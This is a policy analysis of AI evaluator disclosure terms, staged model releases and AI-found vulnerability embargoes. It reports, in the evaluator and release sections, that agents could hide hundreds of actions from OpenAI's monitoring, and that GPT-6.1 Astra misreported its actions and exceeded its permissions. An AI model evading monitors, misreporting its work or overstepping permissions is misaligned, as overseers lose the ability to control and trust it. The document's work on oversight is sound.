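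Despite these costs, Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. The evaluator would keep editorial control. The developer would have a narrow right to redact, and the evaluator would say whether any redaction is material to its conclusions. The developer would also publish a response, with a timetable for the recommendations it accepts and reasons for those it rejects. By default, SB 53 also requires large developers to send California their assessments of internal risk every quarter.

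A fixed publication schedule would limit delay in a way that a redaction rule alone does not. If an evaluator has to publish every three months, a developer that wants to hold back a finding must get it removed from a particular report, and the evaluator can say that something important is missing. Without a schedule, the developer can keep asking for more time.

### What developers have accepted so far

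The earliest arrangements concerned written reports. In 2025 METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models and checked the redactions in the public version. METR (2025) found them justified on balance and accurately marked. METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that included five passages withheld from the public.

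The March 2026 pilot produced a 26-page report for Anthropic. METR (2026) wrote that only some of its own staff received a copy, which was redacted. METR published more detailed findings in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). That report states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not mark each place where some supporting context is missing.

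OpenAI then agreed to two reviews by METR and Redwood in the summer of 2026, on different terms. In the six-day Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the review's scope and terms. Nearly every finding was nonpublic, so OpenAI could have withheld almost all of them. It did not do so, and the evaluators published a detailed report that explained how much the redactions mattered.

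The second review tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, also from Reuters, reported that OpenAI received 61 pages and the public received a broad summary. This time the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. The same three organisations had handled this point differently within weeks, so there was clearly no settled practice.

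| Engagement | What the developer can remove or block | What the public gets | Can readers learn about removals? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | Sensitive details; even some METR staff saw only a redacted version | A first account in March, more detail in May | Partly, through the general statement in the Frontier Risk Report | METR |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Some nonpublic context, but not the report itself | A detailed report by May 2026 | Yes if the removal affects the conclusions; otherwise not always | METR |
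| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, Hugging Face investigation | Any nonpublic information beyond the agreed scope and terms | A detailed report in August 2026 | Yes, the report explains their significance | Charnock and colleagues |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, monitoring pilot | Sensitive information, and everything beyond a broad summary | A summary on 22 October 2026 | Not from the evaluators independently | The Straits Times |
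| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Narrow categories fixed in advance; no veto | METR's risk assessments | Yes, and METR can object publicly | CNA |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely for being unfavourable | Two reports from a four-month pilot | Yes, with their effect on the conclusions | thezvi |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Nonpublic information, and all results on internal-only models | A report on released models after a six-week pilot | Yes, if they meaningfully affect the conclusions | Transluce |

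METR and Goodfire also have agreements from OpenAI's November round. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI acknowledged that this was less than METR had proposed. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers and publish what it learns along the way. thezvi thought Goodfire's arrangement looked much like contract work. It may still make the models safer, but reports to OpenAI's researchers are a poor substitute for public ones.

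### A flaw that the developer calls security-sensitive

Suppose an evaluator discovers that a company's AI agents can hide part of their work from the system that monitors them. The evaluator tells the company the same day. The company starts fixing the flaw and says it is too security-sensitive to publish.

In the monitoring pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. The public heard about it on 22 October, 72 days after the exercise ended. By then OpenAI had told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. Readers learned from the evaluators that the flaw had existed and roughly how serious it was, but not what OpenAI had removed.

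The public would get a first account within weeks and more detail about two months later if publication followed the timetable of METR's March pilot at Anthropic. Under the terms of the Frontier Risk Report, a company could withhold the technical details, and the report might not mark the omission. But METR could not honestly make its general statement about redactions if it had silently left out a flaw that changed its conclusions.

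The terms of the Hugging Face investigation would have let OpenAI delete all mention of the flaw from the report. The evaluators could then have warned readers that a redaction weakened their account, but other developers could not have acted on that warning.

METR's October agreement with Anthropic gives it much more freedom to publish than SecureBio has. METR could report that the flaw exists and how it affects the company's overall risk, though Anthropic could require it to leave out how the flaw works. If Anthropic tried to remove more than that, METR could complain publicly without revealing the disputed material. SecureBio would need Anthropic's approval to publish the same finding, so the public might hear nothing until Anthropic agreed.

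Under its terms with OpenAI, Transluce can't publish a flaw it finds in an internal-only model, however serious, although OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will see the result. The public would have to wait at least until OpenAI released the model or disclosed the flaw itself. If the model is already public, OpenAI could ask for redactions and a delay, and Transluce could say whether the redactions affected its conclusions. Apollo could publish a flaw it had found in its own tests, subject to redaction. If it had only heard about the flaw from an engineer, it would first need OpenAI's attestation or evidence of its own.

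The label "security-sensitive" also needs checking. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* defines a security vulnerability as a reproducible problem that malicious actors could exploit to cause concrete, near-term harm, and that has a specific, feasible fix. Transluce tells the developer about such problems first, much as researchers do with ordinary software flaws, but it puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. The hidden-work flaw would probably count as a security vulnerability if the company could close the gap in its monitoring. If the problem were instead the model's tendency to deceive its overseers, there might be no patch, and a promise to publish "once we have fixed it" could delay the finding for years.

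### The argument over review rights

Developers have a reasonable case for reading reports before the public does. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the two usual reasons for withholding information, the risk of helping malicious actors and commercial sensitivity. Evaluators may work with several companies, and developers worry that evaluators will pass one company's secrets to another. Companies in other industries routinely forbid the firms they hire to share such information without consent. A developer without this protection can refuse to host evaluators, and the public then learns less.

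Another reason Anthropic gives for requiring new evaluators to get its approval before publishing is that they are still learning how its models work. An inexperienced team could misread a test and alarm people unnecessarily. But a right to comment would give the company a chance to correct the mistake without letting it block a correct report, as a right of approval does.

Evaluators mainly reply that trade secrets and safety evidence are often the same information. Details of how a developer trained a model may be valuable to a rival, and may also be the best evidence on whether the model learned to cheat. If the developer alone decides whether to publish them, it can remove the evidence for an unwelcome conclusion and truthfully call it confidential. In September, more than 200 researchers signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from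 retaliation. In October, METR proposed private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access.

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without the company's editorial control, and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. Yet on 5 October both companies were still negotiating for strict control over publications, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for The Indian Express story. Anthropic's position had apparently softened by 8 October, and on 15 October it announced that METR would not be subject to any veto. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not fairly describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. However, a contract that Reuters saw forbade an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's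 consent.

Evaluators can still face pressure when they have formal editorial control. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face incident and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted. This is unusually direct evidence that an evaluator may soften a report without being ordered to. Payment can add to the pressure. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot. Anthropic and Accenture, however, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will evaluate Anthropic's models. An arrangement of that size is hard to reconcile with Charnock and colleagues' advice that evaluators avoid significant commercial ties to the developer.

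The security argument for withholding findings is strongest for the instructions needed to exploit a flaw, and much weaker for the fact that a serious flaw exists. It also weakens once the developer repairs the flaw, whereas a trade secret can stay valuable for years. An agreement could therefore delay security details until the flaw is repaired or a set date arrives, whichever comes first, and allow permanent redaction only for trade secrets that the public doesn't need in order to judge the risk. The developer would then have to specify whether it was withholding security details or a trade secret.

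Critics of OpenAI's November terms worry more about what evaluators will never see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could set different terms for each assessor and withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, where employees might mention problems that aren't in any formal document. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why the auditors had to, given what Sam Altman had already promised. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that assessors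 can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo may be the first to test how far disclosing the limits on an evaluator's access can make up for them. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Nightingale's researchers thought OpenAI's restrictions could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain these restrictions "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the deal. If Apollo can't tell whether OpenAI's models would work against the company, it can at least publish that it doesn't know and which missing access prevented it from finding out.

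## Staged release of models

Staged release means giving access to a model to successive groups, usually vetted ones first, instead of to everyone at once. It delays access, but the developer can still announce the capability on the first day. Early users are supposed to use the time to prepare, for example by fixing software that the model could break into.

### GPT-2

OpenAI began a staged release of GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several fairly convincing paragraphs, in February 2019. It published a paper, sample texts and a small version of the model, but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* attributes the strategy to OpenAI's policy team under Jack Clark,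 who later co-founded Anthropic. Dario Amodei led the research team that built the model.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This could mean that the delay had worked or that GPT-2 had never been dangerous. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*, thinks GPT-2 was never dangerous, but that the caution was reasonable because OpenAI did not know what text generated on demand would do to the world. Bau (2026) recalled wondering whether withholding the model was meaningful.

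### Claude Mythos Preview

The public first got a weak version of GPT-2, whereas Anthropic gave the full version of Mythos Preview to a few organisations. Its staff had used an early version since 24 February 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that it was extending access to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own and open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output. It also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

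Anthropic published its model card at once and promised a public report on the project within 90 days. In a later update, it gave totals and selected examples but withheld the details of partners' findings until users had widely installed the patches. Bloomberg's editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) praised the combination of withholding the model, publishing its abilities and briefing the government as public-spirited.

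Anthropic set no date for wider access. It said it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and planned to try them on a less risky model. In June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's page of Mythos announcements. It then released a successor in two forms. Fable 5 was available to the public with its hacking and biology abilities blocked, and Mythos 5, without those blocks, was available only to trusted partners. A government order later interrupted access to both.

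The original restriction went beyond what the company's own safety policy required, according to a summary of the model card by hugobowne.

Partners also had to keep their findings confidential at first. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026), a Reuters report, quoted an Anthropic spokesperson as saying there was "never a specific Glasswing NDA". But the agreements that partners signed contained confidentiality terms. Partners had asked for these because they feared that attackers would target them and wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings. *Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings* (Security Boulevard, 2026) said that partners were, as a result, barred from sharing findings.

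In *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*, a statement from his office, Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer said no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent cyber risks. He had already written to Anthropic to ask for a change. In mid-May, about five weeks after the announcement, the company told partners that they could generally reveal their involvement. They could also share findings and tools with other companies, regulators, software maintainers, the press or the public, as long as they followed responsible disclosure norms. One security executive told Security Boulevard that competition from Daybreak, a similar programme at OpenAI, was a more believable explanation for the change. Anthropic kept the model itself restricted.

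### OpenAI's hold on Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, reported that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, then an unreleased model. Under OpenAI's rules, a model is critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

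The statement contained no test scores. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. The delay was OpenAI's own decision, whereas it had held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The hold also slowed training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, partly in response to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI was still delaying its largest planned training run until it had more evidence that the models behaved as intended. It restarted that run on 28 August.

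On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the critical rating, published some results and said the safeguards were now good enough for release. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests designed to get around its limits, up from 59% for an earlier model. A small group of testers would get access to its advanced hacking abilities first, followed by defenders in the Daybreak programme. The model went on general release later that month.

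The decision to end the hold was OpenAI's. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. California's SB 53 adds an outside check by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and letting the Attorney General seek penalties if they do not. But OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether they do, so the Attorney General would struggle to prove that the company had released Astra too early.

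A developer can also rewrite its framework. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's ability to control them, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios.

### The holds of September and November

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. This time the concern was more about the model's behaviour than its hacking ability. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to do more than it had permission to do. OpenAI's head of safety systems told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

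It is unclear whether OpenAI delayed the model or cancelled it. The Associated Press (2026) called it a delay, but Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reported a cancellation and said OpenAI hoped to build later models on the same base. If so, the public would get a successor instead of this model. Either way, release depended on OpenAI's own standard, which only OpenAI could apply.

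Two months later, on 30 November, Amodei announced several delays at Anthropic in one essay. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that the company will extend this delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by then. Some coverage confused the delays. For example, Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described the six weeks as a delay to a model's release.

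Separately, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous use. The pause had no end date. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. The passage Johnson quotes explains why the company was waiting but does not name the models or describe what they can do. The public therefore learned much less about them than it had about Mythos Preview in April.

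Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes Anthropic's steps as voluntary and unilateral, and hopes to formalise them over time. For now, Anthropic can end any of these delays when it likes. It went public on 19 November, so investors could perhaps sue if it lied about a delay, but probably not if it changed its plans.

### How long a head start should last

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) models staged release as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a plan and the others respond to it. The developer moves first by choosing how many week-long rounds attackers must wait for a new AI model. Defenders get the model immediately, while attackers keep using the previous generation until the wait ends. The developer can also set no wait, so that everyone gets the model immediately, or withhold it from both sides for the whole game.

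An attacker and a defender then compete over the same software flaws for 48 rounds. Each side attempts one step per round, and its AI model determines the chance of success. The attacker must find a flaw and write a working exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Once the defender ships a patch, the attacker can instead identify the flaw by studying the patch. The defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then take about nine more rounds to install it. In each round that the attacker uses an exploit, the damage is proportional to the share of users still unprotected.

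Landolt and colleagues solve this contest backwards from the last round, which gives the expected damage for each possible wait when both sides play as well as they can. The developer then picks the wait with the highest payoff:

developer's payoff = defenders' welfare − (cost of delay per round × rounds of delay)

Defenders' welfare is minus the sum of the expected damage and the cost of their own work. A longer wait protects defenders but costs the developer money.

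A simplified calculation shows why the order of access matters. A step that succeeds with probability *p* each round takes 1/*p* rounds on average. By the study's estimates, moving from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview raises the chance of finding a flaw from 0.22 to 0.31, of writing an exploit from 0.14 to 0.26, of writing a patch from 0.24 to 0.31, and of testing the patch successfully from 0.29 to 0.37. Shipping the patch always takes one round. With Opus 4.6, the attacker needs 1/0.22 + 1/0.14, or about 11.7 rounds, to find a flaw and write an exploit. The last column counts one round of attacks on wholly unprotected users as 1 and assumes that the attacker strikes every round until everyone has the patch.

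| Who has the new model | Exploit ready after | Patch shipped after | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 rounds | 13.2 rounds | 6.0 |
| Both sides | 7.1 rounds | 10.2 rounds | 7.6 |
| Defender only | 11.7 rounds | 10.2 rounds | 3.1 |

Giving both sides the new model makes things worse in this example. It shortens the attacker's path by 40%, but shortens the defender's path, counted until the last user has installed the patch, by only 14%, because a better model doesn't make users install patches faster. A head start for the defender roughly halves the damage, provided it lasts the 12 or so rounds that the attacker needs with the older model. Some damage remains because only about a sixth of users have the patch when the exploit is ready.

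Part of the attacker's advantage in the example arises because Mythos Preview improved most at writing exploits. If every probability had risen by the same proportion, the interval between exploit and patch would hardly have changed. The full model gives a similar result over a longer period. When both sides move together from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, but defenders' welfare changes little, from −13.8 to −13.2. Giving defenders a head start with Mythos Preview improves their welfare to −9.5 and cuts the frequency of attacks to 0.26.

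For the release of Mythos Preview, the developer's best choice was to make attackers wait 24 rounds, or about 168 days, when attackers and defenders were competing over two flaws. With one flaw, the best delay was typically 12 rounds. To check how much these results depended on their estimates, Landolt and colleagues varied the estimates at random, 150 times for each of four changes of model. Giving defenders early access was the best choice in 80 to 95% of these draws, and the share was highest for Mythos Preview.

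Those percentages are less reassuring than they look, because they rest on probabilities guessed by GPT-5.1, which played five security experts reading test results and model cards. The random draws reflect how much the five disagreed, so they would not reveal a mistake that all five shared. The researchers also had no public data on what delay costs a developer. Early access stayed the best choice across the range of costs they tried, but the ideal length varied a good deal, so the case for some head start is much stronger than the case for 168 days.

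### Objections to delaying access

The game leaves out the developer's own staff, who have access to the new model throughout. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the summer of 2026, argues that this internal access is the most dangerous part of a delay. If a company withholds a model but uses it to build the next one, the public falls further behind, and an eventual release brings a large jump in ability that society has had little chance to prepare for. A model with bad goals could also shape its successor before anyone tests the successor for release, and a few people would control abilities nobody else had.

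The essay recommends delaying public access only if the developer also slows development and internal use. By that standard, OpenAI's August hold and Anthropic's November delays look better than the restriction on Mythos Preview, because the first two also slowed training or limited internal use. The essay accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but tentatively concludes that releasing Mythos soon after training would have been best.

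Announcing a capability early makes the eventual jump less surprising. But according to the essay, only full public use shows what a model can do, and giving access to selected partners misses most of the benefit. Releasing a version with the dangerous abilities blocked, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, seems a reasonable compromise, because people can get used to most of the model while defenders work on the rest.

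Staged release favours those who get access first. Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, argued that workers and watchdogs needed to be included too. An IT director told Security Boulevard that keeping the findings among "an elite tier of tech firms" had created an untenable imbalance in security. The game cannot be used to decide which defenders should get access first, because it treats them all as one player.

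A small hospital benefits when Microsoft repairs software the hospital uses, but it gets much less from the programme if it depends on software from a company that Anthropic did not invite. Letting partners share their findings and adding 150 organisations helped with this problem, though Anthropic still decided who qualified.

Each additional partner also adds a way for access to leak. In the game, attackers get nothing until the wait is over, but a theft would end the head start without any announcement. Five days before Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview, Gottheimer had asked the company to explain recent leaks of its source code, according to Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026). Leaked source code does not mean that the model itself was stolen, but it makes it harder to trust that a company can keep a model secure for half a year.

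Rivals are probably the hardest problem, since they can legally end a head start by releasing comparable models. According to WPXI, Amodei wrote in November that leading American developers usually trail one another by only a few months, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A 168-day wait could easily outlast such a lead. OpenAI first commented on Astra exactly four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If OpenAI had released Astra without restrictions that day, attackers would have had a comparable model however carefully Anthropic guarded its own.

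Anthropic used a similar argument when it dropped its promise to pause. It reasoned that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped to add safeguards while others went ahead without them. This is a good reason for developers to coordinate their delays, but a weaker one for refusing to delay alone, because a delay of even a few months lets defenders repair a lot of software. Mozilla used its early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox. Rivals may also copy a delay instead of exploiting it. OpenAI gave testers and then defenders first access to Astra's strongest hacking tools, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview, although no known agreement between the two companies required it.

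## Embargoes on security flaws found by AI

Someone who finds a security flaw in another organisation's software usually tells the maker privately, gives it time to write a patch, and then publishes the flaw. This practice is called coordinated disclosure, and the period before publication is called an embargo. The system worked fairly well while people found flaws slowly. In 2026 AI models began finding thousands of them, and in November two prominent finders, Google's Project Zero and Anthropic, announced shorter deadlines.

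### From private notice to publication

The embargo begins when the finder privately reports the flaw to the maker. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which the team followed from 2021 until November 2026, the maker had 90 days to release a patch. If it met that deadline, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the details, to give users time to install the patch. For example, if the maker released a patch on day 47, Project Zero published on day 77. If the maker missed the deadline, Project Zero published on day 90, although a maker that was nearly finished could ask for 14 more days. If attackers were already using the flaw, the maker had only seven days to release a patch.

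A patch protects users only after it reaches their devices. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, described an "upstream patch gap", the period when a component's maker has fixed a flaw but the companies that use the component in their products haven't yet passed the fix on.

These embargoes are mostly a matter of custom. Project Zero sets its own deadlines, and nobody can force the software's maker to write a patch. The maker hurries because it knows the flaw will be published, and the finder waits because publishing early would endanger users and lose the makers' trust.

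Some bug bounty programmes restrict finders more tightly. Anthropic's asks people who find flaws in its systems not to reveal even that a flaw exists without the company's written permission. Google is becoming more open. According to its *Expanding Transparency*, it will automatically publish reports submitted from 1 December 2026 that earn $10,000 or more, once at least 30 days have passed since the fix.

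### Shorter clocks

Google's Project Zero now publishes flaws on a fixed day, whether or not a patch exists. It told vendors that AI helps attackers find flaws and turn patches into working attacks almost at once, so withholding details after a patch gives users a false sense of secrecy. The team also finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year, and it no longer has time to negotiate over each one, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026).

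Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps a wait after the patch but cuts the time allowed for writing one.

| Finder | Serious flaw with no patch | Details of a patched flaw | Flaw under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | Day 90 | 30 days after the patch | 7 days |
| Project Zero, since November 2026 | Day 90, falling to day 60 on 2 February 2027 and day 30 on 3 January 2028 | The same day as if there were no patch | 7 days, under a separate Google policy |
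| Anthropic, flaws reported before 2027 | Day 90 | 45 days after the patch | 7 days |
| Anthropic, flaws reported from 1 January 2027 | Day 30 (day 45 for less serious flaws) | 30 days after the patch | 7 days |

Project Zero's change at first lengthens the embargo for makers that patch quickly. The flaw patched on day 47 now becomes public on day 90 instead of day 77. From 2028, the same flaw would become public on day 30, which is 17 days before its patch.

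The case for shorter embargoes depends heavily on how often two parties find the same flaw. If there is a 0.1% chance each day that someone else finds a flaw, it has a 91% chance of staying private for 90 days. If the daily chance is 1%, this falls to 40%, and the chance of staying private for even 30 days is only 74%. These rates are invented, but Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve. Google receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, which also suggests more rediscovery, though part of the increase may reflect a larger number of reports.

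Embargoed flaws may also leak more directly through AI services. In May 2026 a contributor to an open-source security mailing list, archived by Openwall (2026), worried that maintainers were pasting details of flaws into public AI services whose operators might train later models on them. The contributor asked whether shorter embargoes would reduce the risk.

Makers object that shorter deadlines don't give them more staff. Those Project Zero consulted warned that an immediate switch to a shorter deadline would expose unfixed flaws and push them to fix the flaws Project Zero reported ahead of more severe ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* says some might stop trying. Security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers would eventually burn out and give up.

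The two finders also disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its disclosure date. Project Zero ignores severity, because attackers are just as likely to find a severe flaw as a mild one. Anthropic gives makers less time to fix severe flaws. Its approach seems better suited to an overworked maintainer, who has to decide what to fix first.

### What Anthropic has found and withheld

Anthropic publishes running totals on a dashboard. The Decoder reported the dashboard's figures for Mythos Preview as of 22 May. The later figures from Anthropic (2026) cover all Claude models.

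| Stage | Mythos Preview, 22 May 2026 | All Claude models, 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reported flaws directly to maintainers without outside review, and some of these may be false alarms.

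Anthropic gives no total for what it is withholding, but its figures allow a rough estimate. In November, 4,458 reported flaws had no known patch. Outside firms had confirmed about 4,100 more flaws than Anthropic had reported through them, though some of these were duplicates or already known. Around 28,000 other candidates had apparently been neither reviewed by outsiders nor reported to a maintainer, and many of them may not be real flaws.

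The disclosure period starts only when Anthropic reports a flaw, so most of these candidates have no publication deadline. Anthropic attributes the backlog to the time people need to check each finding. It also tries not to send maintainers more reports than they can handle. This is considerate, but it may leave users exposed for a long time to flaws known only to Anthropic and perhaps an attacker.

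Even where deadlines exist, they have been flexible. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, a June analysis from the security company VulnCheck, Garrity counted ten findings that were still secret after the 90-day limit. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reported that in November Anthropic gave maintainers 30 more days for serious flaws that were already overdue. Nobody outside Anthropic can enforce the deadlines, which its policy describes as aims, and maintainers who are making progress can get an extension.

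The dashboard also leaves out most of the flaws Mythos has found, because Anthropic's partners run the model on their own software. A survey of some partners counted at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) found that notable organisations published around 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing suggests that Mythos contributed to the increase, though other AI tools probably did too.

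### Proving a finding without revealing it

Anthropic has published cryptographic hashes of many withheld findings. By 2 November, its public ledger held 7,349 hashes for flaws it had reported or planned to report.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes how the company records a flaw in a ledger. Anthropic writes a document in a fixed format that names the software and describes the flaw, its location and the steps to reproduce it. It then runs the document through SHA-3-512, a public formula that turns a text of any length into a string of 512 bits. The same document always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Anthropic puts the string in the ledger and keeps the document secret.

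If the document that Anthropic publishes after the embargo produces the string in the ledger, the document existed when the string appeared there, because nobody knows a practical way to write a different document that produces the same string. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the document either. An attacker could guess the document's text and test each guess, which might work if the text were only "there is a flaw in this browser" but would not work for a page of technical detail.

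The hash can't prove that the flaw is real or serious, or that the date beside it is correct. That date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared in the ledger. To prove when the hash appeared, an outsider needs a copy of the ledger from that day.

A company could also cheat by publishing thousands of hashes and quietly deleting those that turned out embarrassing. Anthropic promises never to remove a hash and marks withdrawn findings instead. Outsiders can check this too if they keep old copies. But the ledger has hashes for fewer than a fifth as many findings as Anthropic's list of candidates, so outsiders can learn little from it about the rest.

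### The HAWK attack

HAWK was a proposed digital signature method, meant to let computers check who sent a message even if attackers had quantum computers. In May 2026 it and eight other schemes reached the third round of a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. Mythos Preview, working with one Anthropic researcher, then found a much faster attack on it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) estimates that breaking the smallest version would take 2<sup>38</sup> steps instead of 2<sup>64</sup>, about 67 million times fewer. The larger versions remained impractical to break.

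Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July, between four and just over eight weeks later. It also consulted academics and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, on dates it did not specify. Everyone else learned of the attack on 28 July, when Anthropic also announced it on NIST's public mailing list. The designers had helped verify the result, according to The Hacker News (2026).

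HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. According to the notice on the Hawk website, obvious repairs, such as doubling the scheme's parameters, would have made it uncompetitive. The embargo therefore ended without a patch, but HAWK didn't need one because nobody was using it to protect anything. The wait mainly gave Anthropic and the designers time to check the attack.

Even this harmless embargo kept important information about HAWK from other researchers. On 25 June, four of them published a different attack on the scheme, which they thought might be far more powerful. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) describes using AI models to test that attack over 48 hours and finding that one of its assumptions failed. By the time Saarinen published this on 5 July, HAWK's designers already knew about an attack that worked, but others studying the scheme that month did not.

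A much longer embargo might not have kept the weakness in HAWK secret. Another team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026). Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that a human reached similar results later that week. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) pointed out that Mythos had combined well-known tools instead of inventing new mathematics, which suggests that others could have done the same.

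Anthropic acknowledged that it would be harder to decide when to disclose an attack on a cryptographic method that protects real traffic. Replacing such a method can take years, and NIST's effort to standardise quantum-resistant ones has already lasted nearly a decade. Publishing the attack after 30 days would expose everyone who had not switched, but it would be unlikely to stay secret until they had. In its new policy, Anthropic promises to agree a timeline with makers when a flaw requires a change to a technical standard, which postpones the difficult decision of how long to wait.

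### Embargoes set by law

China has turned parts of coordinated disclosure into law. Its *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* took effect on 1 September 2021. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must tell the industry ministry within two days. Finders may not publish before the maker has a fix, unless they consult the maker and the authorities assess the case first. Finders also may not disclose an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation or person other than the product's maker.

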